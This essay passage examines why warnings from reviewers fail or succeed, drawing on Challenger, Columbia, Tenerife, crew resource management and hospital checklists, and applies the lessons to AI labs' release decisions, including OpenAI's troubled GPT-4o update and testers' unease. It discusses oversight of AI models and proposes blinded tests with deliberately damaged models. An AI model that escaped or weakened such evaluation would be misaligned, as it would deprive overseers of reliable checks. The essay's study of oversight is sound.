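In the four cases where the warning failed, the people in charge would carry on unless somebody persuaded them to stop. OpenAI asked whether vague doubts were enough to withhold an update. NASA's managers asked Thiokol to justify a delay. The KLM aircraft was already moving, and the doctors were already working on the tube. This default is hard to change even after a disaster. When foam struck the shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Accident investigators found that managers had again expected the engineers to prove there was a problem. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts.

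The table simplifies who had the power to stop the work. Thiokol as a company effectively had a veto, because NASA's managers had said they wouldn't launch against its advice. The engineers who saw the danger didn't have one, and their managers gave up the company's veto. An organisation that grants a reviewer a veto therefore has to decide which person holds it.

A duty to reply would have helped in some of these cases. If Thiokol's managers had been required to send the engineers' objection, with their reasons for rejecting it, to the officials making the final decision, those officials would at least have known about it. AI companies have no such duty towards outside evaluators, and the Belfer Center's survey found a specific, credited public response to only 25 of 179 significant findings. A duty to reply would not have helped at Tenerife, where the captain did reply to the flight engineer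 but didn't check with the controller first.

One success and four failures can't show which condition matters most. GPT-6.1 differed from GPT-4o in the kind of evidence, the seriousness of the fault and the political circumstances, and any of these might explain the different outcomes.

### Teaching crews to speak up and captains to listen

Airlines responded to Tenerife and several similar accidents with *crew resource management*, which trains crews to share information and make decisions. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979, and United Airlines began one of the first full programmes in 1981. In 1978, a United aircraft had run out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, after the captain became absorbed in a landing gear problem. The flight engineer had mentioned the falling fuel level but never insisted.

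The training teaches junior crew to state a concern plainly and to repeat it more forcefully if they get no proper answer. A flight engineer might first ask whether the other aircraft has left the runway, then say that it hasn't reported clear, and finally tell the captain to stop. Captains learn to ask for objections and to treat them as information. The linguist Charlotte Linde studied recordings of flight crews and found that softened suggestions were less likely to succeed than direct ones. This fits the difference between the two warnings at Tenerife, although crew members may also soften the suggestions they are less sure of.

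Researchers have good evidence that the training changes how people behave. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations in 2001 and found that participants generally liked the courses, changed their attitudes, and often worked together better in simulators and on real flights. They couldn't establish that the training reduced accidents. Airline accidents are too rare to compare trained and untrained crews, and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control were all improving during the same decades.

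Supporters of the training often mention United flight 232, which lost its flight controls over Iowa in 1989. The captain credited the training with helping the crew and an off-duty instructor steer the aircraft using engine power alone, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. But people cite this flight because it ended relatively well, just as the accident reports are about flights that ended badly.

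### A checklist with the power to stop a doctor

Hospitals in Michigan gave intensive-care nurses the power to stop a doctor's procedure, which is a stronger measure than training. Doctors often put a *central line*, a long thin tube, into a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In 2004, hospitals across the state began using a programme designed by Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University. Doctors were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, wear a sterile gown, cover the patient with a sterile sheet, avoid veins in the groin where possible, and remove lines that the patient no longer needed. A nurse watched with a checklist and could halt the procedure if the doctor skipped a step, except in an emergency.

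This arrangement reverses most of the conditions in the table. The nurse doesn't need to know how to insert a central line or prove that this patient will get an infection. The nurse can easily see whether the doctor has put on a gown, the rule is written down, and the doctor has to meet it before continuing. Pronovost's team had tried an earlier version at Johns Hopkins, where nurses had to intervene in about a third of the first 38 insertions they monitored.

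Pronovost, Needham and colleagues reported the Michigan results in 2006, from 103 intensive-care units. The average unit had 7.7 infections for every 1,000 days that patients spent with a line before the programme, and 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a fall of 82%. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections. A later study found that rates were still low after three years.

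The Michigan study had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Two later studies help with this problem, but their results conflict.

Jill Marsteller and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 45 intensive-care units belonging to two American hospital groups. In units that started the programme at once, the rate fell from 4.48 infections per 1,000 line-days to 1.33, while in units assigned to wait it fell from 2.71 to 2.16. The waiting units' rate fell below 1 after they joined. The trial was fairly small and its two arms started from different rates, but the programme's effect was still clear after adjustment for other differences.

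The English version, called Matching Michigan, covered about 200 units and introduced the programme in stages. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 line-days, but the decline didn't speed up when a unit received its training, and units still waiting for training were improving too. Julian Bion and colleagues concluded that much of the fall was part of a wider trend. English hospitals were already working hard to reduce infections, and staff may have adopted some of Michigan's methods before they officially started.

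So the whole package probably works in hospitals that aren't already doing most of it. None of these studies tested the nurse's power to stop a doctor separately from the chlorhexidine, the training and the regular reports of each unit's infection rate. Testing that power separately would take a trial in which every unit used the same checklist but only some let nurses halt the procedure.

The method also depends on knowing the right steps beforehand. A written rule gives little help to a reviewer who can only say that something feels wrong. A nurse with a checklist can see that a doctor hasn't washed his hands, but OpenAI's testers in 2025 had no checklist item for what bothered them.

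### The warnings that inquiries never see

Accident reports may be badly misleading about how often warnings are right, because investigators start from a disaster and look for anyone who foresaw it. They rarely examine launches that went well despite an engineer's objection.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 launches would end in disaster, that engineers object to 8 of those 10 and to 99 of the other 990, and that managers overrule every objection. Inquiries into the 10 disasters will find 8 overruled warnings and probably conclude that managers should have listened. Yet 99 of the 107 warnings were false alarms, so the managers were right to overrule 93% of them. The engineers' recall is 80% and their false-rejection rate is 10%, which would be a very good performance for many of the reviewers in the experiments. Most of the engineers' objections are still mistaken because disasters are rare.

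Ignoring an objection can also be sensible for an AI model. It mostly was in Tanveer's experiment, where the producer kept correct answers that its own review had rejected.

Knowing the outcome also changes how a warning reads. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely all along, and usually don't notice the effect. The testers' comment that GPT-4o seemed "slightly off" sounds ominous to anyone who knows how the April update turned out. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model within a year, and it doesn't say in its account whether testers had also felt uneasy about the ones that caused no trouble. If they always felt uneasy, their unease in April carried little information. Thiokol's objection, by contrast, should have stood out. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who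 spent years studying the decision, the company had never before recommended against a launch.

The same problem affects the six conditions. Every airliner has a captain and a timetable, and most hospitals have senior doctors and junior nurses. Rank and deadlines would turn up in nearly any set of accidents, even if they had nothing to do with the causes. To show that rank and deadlines make warnings fail, researchers would have to compare these accidents with ordinary days when the same pressures existed and somebody listened to the warning.

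This is a strong objection to counting cases, but it doesn't excuse every decision above. In the example, stopping for every warning would mean about 12 needless delays for each disaster prevented. That is well worth it if a delay lasts a day and a disaster kills seven people. At Tenerife, the captain could have stopped early in his take-off run and radioed the controller, which would have taken a few minutes. OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what its testers had noticed. When checking takes this little time, a decision-maker should check even if the warning is probably wrong. The argument is weaker when heeding a warning is itself dangerous, as cutting open a patient's neck would be if she could still breathe.

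A warning leads to one of four outcomes, and only one of them is well recorded.

| | The danger was real | The danger wasn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Warning overruled | An accident, and often an inquiry | Nothing happens, and people forget the warning |
| Warning heeded | No accident, so nobody can be sure | A needless delay, which looks the same |

The cases in the lower row are hard to judge because heeding a warning usually prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody will find out how much harm it would have done. A company can still test a model it has withheld, just as engineers could test a suspect seal in a laboratory after postponing a launch.

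An organisation could fill in the rest of the table by keeping a log. Before each decision, reviewers would enter their objections and how likely they thought it was that something would go wrong. The decision-maker would record a response with reasons. Someone else would later check what happened, even when everything seemed fine. After a few hundred entries, the organisation would know its uptake and how often each reviewer's objections were justified. To estimate recall, it would also have to examine some of the work that nobody objected to, because the log wouldn't include flaws that everyone missed.

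Aviation already collects some data of this kind. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report dangerous incidents, including those that harmed nobody, confidentially to a system run by NASA. These reports are voluntary, so they don't measure how common a problem is. In *line operations safety audits*, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the crew's mistakes and who catches them. Crews may be more careful when observed, but the flights aren't selected by outcome.

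Simulator studies avoid the selection because the experimenters know about the danger in advance. In a 1971 study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the approach to landing. In about a quarter of the simulated flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer hadn't taken control in time. An AI company could run a similar exercise by giving its testers a mix of sound and deliberately damaged models, without telling the testers or the managers which were which. It could then count how many damaged models the testers objected to, and how many of those the managers approved for release.
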